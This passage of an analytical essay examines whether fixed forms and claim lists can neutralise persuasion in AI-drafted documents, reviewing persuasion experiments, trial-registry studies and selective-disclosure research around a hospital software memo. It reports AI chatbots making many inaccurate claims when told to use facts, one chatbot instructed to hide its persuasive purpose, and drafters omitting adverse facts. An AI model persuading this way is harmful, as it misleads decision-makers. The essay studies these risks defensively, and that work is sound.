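These effects are large, and the first is an effect on what people chose, which few experiments on neutral wording measured. Wiencke reports that 65% of people given the standard text in the heart disease trial overestimated the drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more. But the standard text contained no data on benefits, so those readers had to guess. The trials varied both whether readers had the key facts and whether they read a table or prose. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest by 2013, as co-founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

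In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 UK residents information about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults. To isolate the effect of format, they presented the same content as either a table or text. Participants in the preregistered study answered 12 comprehension questions with the information in front of them.

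Table readers understood more, by 0.39 standard deviations, so the average table reader did better than roughly 65% of text readers. When both groups answered from memory about six weeks later, the advantage had shrunk to 0.12 standard deviations. The groups did not differ in whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative, how much they trusted the information or how well informed they felt.

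A form's layout therefore seems to help people understand the content, but the bigger gains in the 2009 trials probably came from adding facts that the standard text lacked. We can't be certain, because the studies used different drugs and questions. Brick and colleagues also chose treatments with no clearly right answer and predicted that decisions would not change, so their result does not rule out an effect on decisions when one option is plainly better.

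For the hospital, the choice of questions therefore matters more than the neatness of the table. A form that only rearranged the memo's seven facts might help the director understand them, but she would still not know about the outages.

### The same trial in a registry and a journal

Forms can also affect how much writers disclose. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) compared two accounts of the same drug trials. One was the entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry where researchers post results in standard tables without discussion or conclusions. The other was the medical journal article, where researchers have much more freedom over what to include and how to word it.

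The team drew a random sample of 600 completed trials with results in the registry and searched for matching articles. Half of the eligible trials had no matching article, and some further exclusions left 202 pairs to compare. Two reviewers extracted the data from each source and checked it against a list of essential items. For example, a complete report of serious adverse events had to give the number in each treatment group.

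| Complete information on | Registry entry | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |
| Adverse events overall | 73% | 45% |
| The main measure of benefit | 79% | 69% |
| Numbers of patients assigned, lost and analysed | 64% | 48% |

The largest gap is in serious adverse events, which a writer who wants a drug to look good has the most reason to play down. The registry had more information on them than the article in 73 pairs and less in one. Both documents in a pair describe the same trial, so differences between good and bad trials cannot explain the gap.

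The form may explain only part of the difference. US law requires many trials to post their results, and registry staff review each submission and can ask for corrections. Riveros and colleagues think both the form and these checks could have contributed, but their comparison cannot separate the two effects. The study's reviewers also knew which source they were reading, which may have biased their assessments. The hospital should probably copy the checks as well as the form, by having someone send back incomplete answers before the director sees them.

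### Blank forms and empty answers

Those percentages cover only trials with posted results, and many trials never have any. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found results on ClinicalTrials.gov for about 39% of 12,240 cancer trials. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*, a study of German centres, found summary results in a registry for less than 10% of trials. The law may not have required results to be posted for some of these trials. Still, a form helps little if people can skip it, so the director would need to refuse to consider a purchase until she had a completed one.

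A completed form can also be uninformative. FDA rules require drug advertisements to include information on "effectiveness". Schwartz and Woloshin explain that the FDA takes this word to mean what the drug is for rather than how well it works, so a company can meet the requirement without giving any figures. Only 13% of the magazine advertisements they analyzed contained data on benefits.

The official label for doctors has a similar problem. Abilify's label stated that the drug "was superior to placebo" in reducing depression scores, but not by how much. FDA guidance suggested giving less detail when a new drug's effects are typical of its class or hard to translate into clinical practice. Under European guidance, patient leaflets include information on benefits "on a case-by-case basis", according to *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*.

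In the hospital's form, an open field for risks could end up with the same kind of boilerplate. "As with any new system, some disruption is possible during the early months" would fit a memo about almost any software. The rewriter could mark an answer as blank if it would be equally true of a competing product. Asking for a number, a date or a named source would also make boilerplate harder to write.

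A well-designed field can elicit an answer that a promoter would rather avoid giving. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces the facts box for the drug aducanumab. According to the box's benefits entry, the two main trials taken together found no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning.

### Whoever designs the form

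A fixed form moves control over what is included from the drafter to the form's designer. Among the trials that Riveros and colleagues compared, 65% gave the number of patients assessed for eligibility in the journal article, but only 1% gave it in the registry entry. Researchers evidently had the number in most cases. Without it, a reader of the registry cannot tell how unusual the chosen patients were.

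A form's default settings also affect what gets reported. The registry's default was to list non-serious adverse events only if they affected more than 5% of patients. Among entries that did not list every event, 99% listed just the most common ones. In a group of 500 patients, a side effect that 24 people suffered could go unlisted without the company hiding anything, because 4.8% is below the threshold the registry's designers chose.

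Small additions by the designer can also change decisions. Schwartz and Woloshin ran a trial in which some people's facts boxes included a short explanation of what was still uncertain about the drugs. With the explanation, 71% chose a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. When the choice was between an older drug and an equally effective new one, 53% picked the older drug with the explanation and 34% without it. These were probably better choices, but a designer with other motives could use the same space to steer people towards worse ones. Schwartz and Woloshin acknowledge that making a box requires many decisions about which trials and outcomes to show. They wrote a handbook to make those decisions consistent and open to inspection, and tested it with seven FDA reviewers.

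The director's own form is not neutral either. With all ten facts available, its six fields cover two of the five favourable facts and four of the five adverse ones. On the selection measure from JANUS, the form scores:

> 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4

The original memo scored 0.6 in the other direction. The director looked for reasons to refuse, so her form has no field for the fall in unfilled shifts, the payroll connection or the discount. That may be sensible for a contract the hospital cannot leave for five years, but a rival who wanted to block the purchase could have written the same questions.

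She should at least know who wrote the form. Vendors may offer buyers a checklist, and the scheduling company's version could include a field for payroll compatibility but none for exit terms. Asking the drafter to suggest the questions would create the same problem. It would be safer for the hospital to agree on the fields with people who want different things from the purchase, such as ward managers, nurses and the finance team, before anyone requests a draft.

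Even then, the trial could turn up something nobody thought to ask about. The hospital could add one open field for the most important fact the other answers leave out. That would bring back some room for persuasion, but it would also keep more of the useful emphasis a good drafter might add. If the field comes last, the director can form a provisional view from the closed answers before she reads it.

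## How much of AI's persuasive effect comes from claims rather than wording?

A form or claim list removes most of the drafter's wording, so how well it protects the director depends on how much of the persuasion came from that wording. Experiments with chatbots suggest that facts and arguments usually persuade people more than tone, rapport or storytelling do. If the same is true of memos, a faithful claim list keeps most of a draft's persuasive effect because it keeps the claims. But the experiments leave a wide range of estimates for that share, and none of them tested a document rewritten to remove persuasive framing.

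### Counting claims in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position over two to ten turns. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

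The models followed one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views first both did worse than the basic one.

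GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The number of such claims in a message or conversation is its information density. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (correlation 0.87).

Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the link could be very weak or almost perfect. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The figure is 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general use.

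### What the 44% measures

It is tempting to read this as saying that claims produce 44% of the persuasion and wording the other 56%, but the estimate measures something else. The researchers first predicted how many claims each condition would produce, given its model, training, instruction and use of personal information. They then tested how much those predictions improved a forecast of people's final opinions, and compared this with the improvement from predicting opinion change directly:

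> share explained = improvement from predicted claims / improvement from predicted opinion change

The 44% is therefore a share of the differences between conditions. Anything that all the conditions have in common drops out. Here is an invented example with three conditions:

| Claims per conversation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 9.0 points |
| 15 | 10.5 points |

Each shift equals 6 points plus 0.3 points for every claim. The number of claims explains 100% of the variation between shifts, but 6 points of each shift would remain even if the model made no claims. Those 6 points could come from fluent prose or from the attention of a patient conversation partner.

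The real figures leave room for something similar. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and the average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the claims would account for:

> 5.6 × 0.30 = 1.7 points

The true contribution of claims is probably larger, because the first few may well persuade more than later ones, and an argument can persuade without being a checkable fact. But a line fitted to conversations full of claims is a poor guide to how persuasive a conversation with none would be.

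The quality of the claims or wording also seems to matter. In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. For the open models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points. The chosen replies may have contained better facts or worded ordinary facts better, but the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

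### More claims and more errors

Messages with denser information were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web access rate each claim, and they counted claims scoring above 50 out of 100 as accurate. Overall, 81% were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

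GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts instruction and fewer than ten without it. Very roughly, that means nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of two.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model was no more persuasive. A claim list would still reproduce the false claims along with the true ones, but it would make each claim easier to find and check.

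### Slowing the AI down

In the 2025 experiments, the number of claims varied along with the instructions and the models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited how much an AI could write, which came closer to changing the amount of information directly.

Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Then 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

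The researchers also held the AI to roughly the length and speed of a debater's replies:

| | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | About 14 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | About 12 | About 10 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | About 10 points |

(The debaters' number of claims is an estimate. Coaching raised it by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3.0 to 4.6.)

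The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points without limits, but the difference was 0.0 points with them (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of their enjoyment of the conversation and of how well the AI had understood them fell by six or seven points. This pattern fits the idea that much of the AI's persuasive effect came from information.

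But the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together. Long replies that arrive instantly may leave people less chance to think of objections, whatever the replies contain. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed part of this problem by putting words and claims into the same statistical model, and claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. These are correlations, and 13 is a small number of groups.

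The results also suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasive effect. The AI with limits made two-thirds fewer claims but kept about 70% of its effect. The coached debaters matched that AI's effect with fewer than half as many claims, and may have done so by picking better arguments or expressing them better.

### Telling the AI only to inform

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested AI persuasion with the facts removed. The 1,290 US participants in their first experiment each believed a conspiracy theory and explained why. GPT-4 summarized each belief in a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 then tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of messages, and the participant rated the sentence again.

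Costello and colleagues varied one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 points | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants told they would debate the AI | 11.9 points | 8.0 to 15.7 |
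| Participants told the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 points | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Two further versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and the falls were again similar to the standard one (13.3 and 10.3 points).

The version in which the AI only informed people is the closest to normalization. The instructions asked the model to describe the evidence and explain which claims were true or false, and did not mention persuasion. Another model rated the persuasive strategies in the first message of each conversation. The informative messages contained about as much factual rebuttal as the standard ones but far less rapport and common ground, and this made no detectable difference to the persuasive effect.

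When the AI could not use evidence or reasoning, it still said that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and they changed beliefs much less. Costello and colleagues cite a similar finding that chatbots discussing the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland were much less persuasive without factual claims.

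After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, removing evidence and reasoning reduced the effect by 7.2 points, or about two-thirds of the standard fall:

> 7.2 / 10.9 = 0.66

This is the nearest thing to a direct estimate of how much facts and arguments contribute, but it is imprecise. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 2.8 to 11.4 points, or from about a quarter of the standard effect to all of it. The instruction also removed several things together, including facts, reasoning and citations. Costello and colleagues therefore did not test a claim list that kept the facts but cut the reasoning between them.

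The experiment was also too small to show that tone has no effect. It could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the standard effect. The interval for the informative version is consistent with losing up to 3.7 points, a third of the effect, by dropping the persuasive goal.

### What a claim list would keep

Based on these experiments, a faithful claim list would probably preserve more than half of an AI draft's persuasive effect, at least when the draft is full of facts. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, because each experiment has a weakness. The 2025 experiments relate persuasion to the number of claims without isolating the claims' effect, the limits on the AI also changed its speed, and the conspiracy experiment has wide margins of error. Their results still point in the same direction, and removing rapport or storytelling did not make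 the AI detectably less persuasive in any of them.

This fits with reader trials of paraphrase, where milder wording had only weak effects. It also makes the JANUS results, where a goal mostly changed framing, less reassuring, because if claims move readers more than framing does, a rewriter could remove nearly all the measurable slant from a draft and leave most of its influence.

There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to memos, because the director reads a document, while nearly all of these participants had a conversation in which the AI could answer their objections. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some people read a 200-word message. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds to 70% of a conversation's effect. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues,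 a single message tailored to the person's reasons kept an estimated 79% of the effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). A written text can therefore persuade people by itself, but neither study varied the number of claims in the single message.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied both the detail and the tone of short written answers from an AI. They had 304 US participants judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an answer. The detailed answers contained more facts, statistics and citations. Separately, they varied how confident each answer sounded, using hedges such as "might" or assertions such as "without a doubt".

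Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also strengthened or weakened people's beliefs, but were less likely to make them switch sides. So tone mattered as well as detail. A rewriter who normalizes an overconfident memo by toning it down might therefore make it more likely to change the director's mind.

Knowing the writer's purpose can also reduce the effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them using facts and evidence. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people who got no disclosure and 13.1 among those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI. They moved by 6.3 points in a third group, which was also told the chatbot's purpose and its actual instructions, including the instruction to hide that purpose.

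The chatbot worked the same way for all three groups, so the persuasive effect of a set of facts is not fixed. Glowing adjectives might alert the director that someone is trying to persuade her, and a plain claim list removes that warning. The rewriter could replace it with a line at the top stating who commissioned the memo and what they want. The evidence that this would help is mixed. Telling people in the conspiracy experiment that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect, but that warning was a single sentence, and even a substantial reduction in persuasion might have gone undetected.

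All of these results concern beliefs, whereas the director has to make a decision. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier work, information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. Their own donation experiment suggests that facts can affect choices. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. However, nobody tested the same AI without the facts, and donating part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than signing a five-year contract.

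The effects on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but fading over months would not help a director who signs the contract the same day.

### Persuasion that should survive

A claim list can do its job and still keep most of a draft's persuasive effect. It is true that ward managers' time on rosters fell from nine hours to four, and this should make the director more inclined to buy the software. In the conspiracy experiment, facts and arguments moved people away from theories that were often false, so a rewriter who prevented this would have left them worse informed.

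Costello and colleagues' results look a lot like what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, although people do not always know what changed their minds.

The debater experiments are less encouraging. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. People seem to have responded to claims without being able to tell which were accurate.

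If that is also true of the director, removing the rhetoric will not make her response to the memo rational. She needs some way to check the claims, and a one-sided set can mislead her even if every claim in it is true.

### Capping the number of claims

If more claims make a memo more persuasive, the hospital could limit how many each memo contains. The best evidence for a limit comes from the AI whose replies were restricted, which made 25 fewer claims and was about 4 points less persuasive.

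A cap might have to be very tight to do much more than that. In the debater experiments, persuasion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each halving should remove about the same number of points. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so each one cost:

> 4.2 / log₂(37/12) = 2.6 points

On this basis, cutting 12 claims to six would leave an effect of about 7 points. This may overstate how much a cap on claims reduces persuasion, because the calculation attributes any effect of shorter and slower replies to the fall in claims. In the conspiracy experiment, telling the AI to be brief cut its claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation and halved its words, but belief fell by as much or, if anything, more. The same formula predicts that this cut would reduce the effect by only 1.5 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

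The hospital memo has only seven factual claims to begin with. Suppose the hospital allows four and leaves the choice to the drafter, which keeps the time saving, the fall in unfilled shifts, the nurses' preference and the discount. The director no longer learns about the training or even the price. The selection score rises from 0.6 to:

> 4/5 − 0/5 = 0.8

The cap was meant to limit the memo's influence, but it made the memo more one-sided, raising the emphasis score of the resulting claim list from 0.43 to the maximum of 1.

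Letting the rewriter choose four claims at random would keep the original balance on average, but would drop both adverse claims one time in seven. The hospital could instead allow the same number of claims on each side. With three each, the drafter would need a third adverse fact and might have to disclose the outages, but could also offer something trivial, such as the need for new passwords. A fixed form is also a kind of cap, but it avoids some of these problems because the reader chooses the topics.

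How well a cap on the number of claims works also depends on why more claims are more persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not establish. Readers may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. A cap would then remove a misleading signal with little loss. Alternatively, each claim may add a little weight, and a cap would then reduce the influence of good evidence along with bad. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one point that a particular reader cares about. If the drafter already knew that the director was worried about staff shortages, it would need only one claim, and a cap would do little to limit its influence.

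The strongest argument for capping the number of claims is probably that it makes checking feasible. The director or her staff could look up sources for ten claims in an afternoon, but might give up on 40 and accept them all. The limit should count whole facts, regardless of how the rewriter splits them. It should apply only to the version the director reads first, and she should still be able to see the remaining claims, so that the hospital doesn't lose information in protecting itself from persuasion.

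### The missing experiment

An experiment could measure how much of an AI-drafted document's persuasive effect remains in a claim list by giving some people the document and others the list, then comparing their decisions. A search of research preprints found no such experiment, although one may exist in a medical or business journal.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied rewriting in the opposite direction. UK adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, and an AI produced another version, which the writers could edit. Readers who did not know which version was which rated the AI versions 7.8 points more confident and 9.5 points clearer, out of 100. Some distortion remained even when the AI only had to rewrite the writer's full paragraph. In a follow-up with new readers, AI versions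 that distorted more were also more persuasive.

Rewriting an opinion can make it more persuasive, which suggests that rewriting could also make it less persuasive. But the extra persuasion could have come from new claims rather than wording. Readers also rated the AI versions 23.4 points more informative, and the AI often worked from bullet points or just a rating of the writer's agreement, so it may have added facts and reasons of its own.

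*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received an AI's prediction either alone or with a neutral, slightly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers recorded how often people followed the prediction and whether their decisions were correct. They expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. However, the model wrote a separate explanation for each level of persuasion, so the neutral explanations were not the persuasive ones with the framing removed. Replacing the neutral explanations with claim lists made from the extremely persuasive ones would make the experiment a test of removing persuasive framing.

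## What can selection and omission still do, and how can missing claims be found?

The hospital memo leaves out the outages, the five-year contract and the two hospitals that gave up on the software. Normalization cannot restore these facts because the rewriter has only the memo, so someone has to look for them outside the document.

### What seven true facts do to the odds

Suppose the operations director starts undecided, with even odds that the purchase is a good one. Let each favourable fact double the odds and each adverse fact halve them. All ten facts leave her where she started:

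> 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, or even odds (50%)

The memo has five favourable facts and two adverse ones:

> 2⁵ × (1/2)² = 8, or 8 to 1 (89%)

A faithful paraphrase or claim list contains the same seven facts, so a director who ignores the wording still reaches 89%. The warm adjectives might raise that figure, and normalization would remove only the increase.

If she learns that three adverse facts are missing, she can halve the odds three times and return to 50%, even without knowing what the facts are. If she learns only that three facts are missing, her answer depends on how the drafter chose which facts to leave out. If it chose at random, she has no reason to move from 89%. But if it would have included any favourable fact it had, the missing three must be adverse, and she should return to 50%.

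The calculation assumes that the facts are independent and equally strong, which real facts seldom are. The time saving and the fall in unfilled shifts come from the same trial, so together they should probably raise the odds by less than a factor of four. A contract that the hospital can't leave for five years might lower the odds by much more than half.

### Why silence should give the drafter away

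In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work on a result that makes omission look self-defeating. If readers are sceptical enough, a sender who wants to persuade them has to disclose everything, however bad.

Suppose a vendor's software went down between zero and four times in a trial, with each number equally likely. The vendor can prove the number or say nothing. If buyers assume that a silent vendor had the average number of outages, two, then a vendor with none or one does better by speaking up. The vendors who stay silent now have two, three or four outages, an average of three, so a vendor with two also speaks up. That raises the average among silent vendors to 3.5, so a vendor with three speaks up too. Buyers can then infer that any vendor who stays silent had four outages. Economists call this process unraveling.

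It depends on several assumptions. Buyers must know that the vendor has the number and wants the sale. The vendor must be able to prove the number at no cost and unable to fake it. There must be room to disclose everything. Buyers must draw the sceptical conclusion, and the vendor must expect them to. Most of these assumptions fail for the hospital memo. The director doesn't know whether the AI system ever saw the outage log or whether it is biased towards buying, and nobody expects a short memo to contain everything.

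Even in a laboratory game where the other conditions hold, readers are not sceptical enough about withheld information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), informed senders chose whether to disclose what they knew to a reader. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and they withheld more when they expected readers to judge the missing information too generously. On average, their expectations were accurate. Many readers did assume the withheld information was better than it was, at least without repeated feedback. A director who buys scheduling software once every five years gets almost no such feedback.

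A partial disclosure does not seem to put readers on guard either. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders could disclose either one attribute or two. Senders with two attributes disclosed more bad news because they expected readers to become suspicious about whatever was missing, especially if they disclosed only one. Readers did not become more suspicious. If the same is true of memos, the director who sees seven facts will not wonder about the other three.

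### Out of sight

Readers may fail to correct for missing facts because they never think of them. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, and added some that disagreed only if fewer than three agreed. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

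For example, someone might see 130, guess "above", and then see 110, 130 and 150. Those four numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate is:

> (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A comparison group had the same information but saw a 70 on the screen for each hidden number. People who had to work out the hidden numbers gave estimates that leaned towards their first number. Among participants who followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully or averaged only what they could see.

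Many people made the same mistake when the hidden numbers were selected at random, so there was no slant to correct for. They made it more often when the arithmetic was harder, even though the missing numbers were no harder to work out. Both results suggest that people did not think of the hidden numbers, and a short on-screen reminder to do so cut the error by about half.

A hospital could copy this reminder by printing "The drafter may have had other facts that do not appear here" above every claim list. This would be easy and would probably help a little. But Enke's participants could work out which way the hidden numbers would change their answer, and the director cannot do that with missing facts.

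### Room for only three facts

A short memo drawn from a large source pool must leave out most facts, so a missing fact is no longer suspicious. Milgrom also analysed this case, in which a sender has many pieces of evidence and can show only a few. A self-interested sender shows the evidence most favourable to its case.

The hospital example can show how much this weakens good news. A favourable fact doubles the odds if it is twice as likely to turn up for a good purchase as for a bad one. Say each fact has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the purchase is good and a one-third chance if it is bad. A memo has room for three facts, the drafter picks favourable ones whenever it can, and all three turn out to be favourable:

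| Facts the drafter could choose from | Odds that the purchase is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 50 | Almost exactly even | 50% |

With ten facts to choose from, a bad purchase has at least three favourable ones 70% of the time, and a good purchase nearly always does. With 50, both almost always do, so the director learns almost nothing from the memo. A reader who takes the three facts at face value puts the chance that the purchase is good at 89% in every row.

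*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this situation. In it, 414 students played as senders or readers. Each round began with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. Red urns held mostly As and Bs, and yellow urns mostly Cs and Ds. The sender could show the reader a limited number of these balls but could not fake them. The sender earned more when the reader thought red was more likely, and the reader earned more for being accurate. Both knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

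These are the results when senders could show up to three balls:

| | 3 balls drawn | 10 drawn | 50 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the permitted balls that senders showed | 63% | 95% | 97% |
| Readers' average overestimate of the chance of red, in points | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Correlation between readers' estimates and the true colour | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| The same correlation for an ideal reader | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

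Senders with only three balls often hid the bad ones, while senders with 50 hardly ever hid anything because they could fill all three places with good balls. A rule that every memo must state three facts would therefore not stop senders with many facts from choosing only the favourable ones, which is the worse problem. Such a rule might achieve little even where hiding was common. When Farina and colleagues simulated it for senders with a single ball, the correlation between estimates and colour went from 0.32 to between 0.32 and 0.34.

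Readers learned about as much when the sender selected three balls from ten as when the sender had only three to show. This was partly because a sender with a red urn could usually find three good balls among the ten, while a sender with a yellow urn often could not. When the sender selected three from 50, readers learned far less.

Readers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not sceptical enough. Unlike those readers, the director doesn't even know how many facts her drafter could choose from.

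The senders were also more honest than the theory predicts. A minority held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone, and this made their messages more informative. An experiment on students playing for small sums can't show whether an AI drafter would have similar scruples.

### Limiting the drafter's choices

If a free choice of facts causes harm, the obvious response is to restrict that choice. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) show that, in certain circumstances, rules limiting what an informed party may choose to disclose can make disclosures more informative and improve decisions. The doubling rule helps explain why the result is limited to those circumstances.

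Suppose the memo has room for one fact. If the hospital picks the topic the drafter must report on, a favourable fact gives odds of 2 to 1 and an adverse one gives 1 to 2. If the drafter can instead choose between two facts, it will report an adverse one only when both are adverse. An adverse fact is then stronger evidence, giving odds of 1 to 4, and a favourable one is weaker, giving 1.6 to 1. On balance, the reader learns slightly more when the drafter chooses.

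With ten facts to choose from, the drafter can almost always find a favourable one, so its report is close to worthless. Restricting choice therefore helps most when the pool is large. Farina and colleagues similarly conclude that rules requiring a sender to report on specified points could either raise or lower how much readers learn. In their model, letting the sender report more facts always helps, as long as readers can attend to them.

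For the hospital, the practical version of this restriction is the fixed form, which works only for questions that someone thought to ask.

### Misleading with the truth

Omission is passive, but a drafter can also mislead actively with true statements, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls paltering. If the director asked how other hospitals had got on with the software, the drafter could reply that five nearby hospitals had bought it. The reply would be true but sound like an endorsement, and a rewriter would find nothing in it to correct.

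It is hard to say how common this is in AI drafts, but there is some evidence about people's public statements. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, compiled 2,216 statements that fact-checkers examined between 2019 and 2025, many of them by politicians. A language model proposed labels for how each statement misled, and human annotators checked the labels against the evidence. This table gives the main mechanism for the 2,052 statements that had one. The last column is a judgement about what a claim list would do in each case.

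| Mechanism | Share | Effect of a claim list |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% | Can separate the evidence from the conclusion |
| Exaggeration or distorted quantities | 22.8% | Can remove inflated wording, but keeps a wrong number |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% | None |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% | Makes the false claim easier to check |
| Wrong context | 11.2% | None, unless the rewriter knows the right context |
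| Wrong attribution | 7.5% | Makes the source easier to check |

Fabrication accounts for only about one case in six, so checking whether each statement is true would miss much of the problem. These shares don't generalize to public debate, still less to AI memos, because fact-checkers choose statements that already look doubtful. Assigning each statement one main mechanism also hides cases where several work together.

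One of Yi's examples is a post comparing poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Its numbers were accurate, but it gave too little attention to the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes that affected incomes, and the choice of poverty measure. Readers were likely to conclude that one president's policies had reduced poverty and the other's had raised it.

The hospital memo has similar gaps, and some involve facts that aren't among the ten in the source pool. It compares the software with the old method of making rosters, which may have been very bad. Suppose unfilled shifts also fell from 6% to 4.5% during those months on the wards without the software. The software could then account for a drop of about half a percentage point instead of two.

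The memo also omits the number of wards in the hospital, which readers need to work out the cost of each hour saved. If there are 20 wards and each manager saves five hours a week, the $240,000 licence saves 5,200 hours a year at about $46 an hour. If there are five wards, each hour saved costs about $185.

At $185 an hour, the hospital might do better to hire a roster clerk. But the memo doesn't mention a clerk or a rival product. It presents the decision as a choice between this software and the old method, and a claim list presents the same two options. No individual claim is false or slanted, so a rewriter who goes through the memo line by line has no natural point at which to notice that an option is missing.

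### Rebuilding the list from the sources

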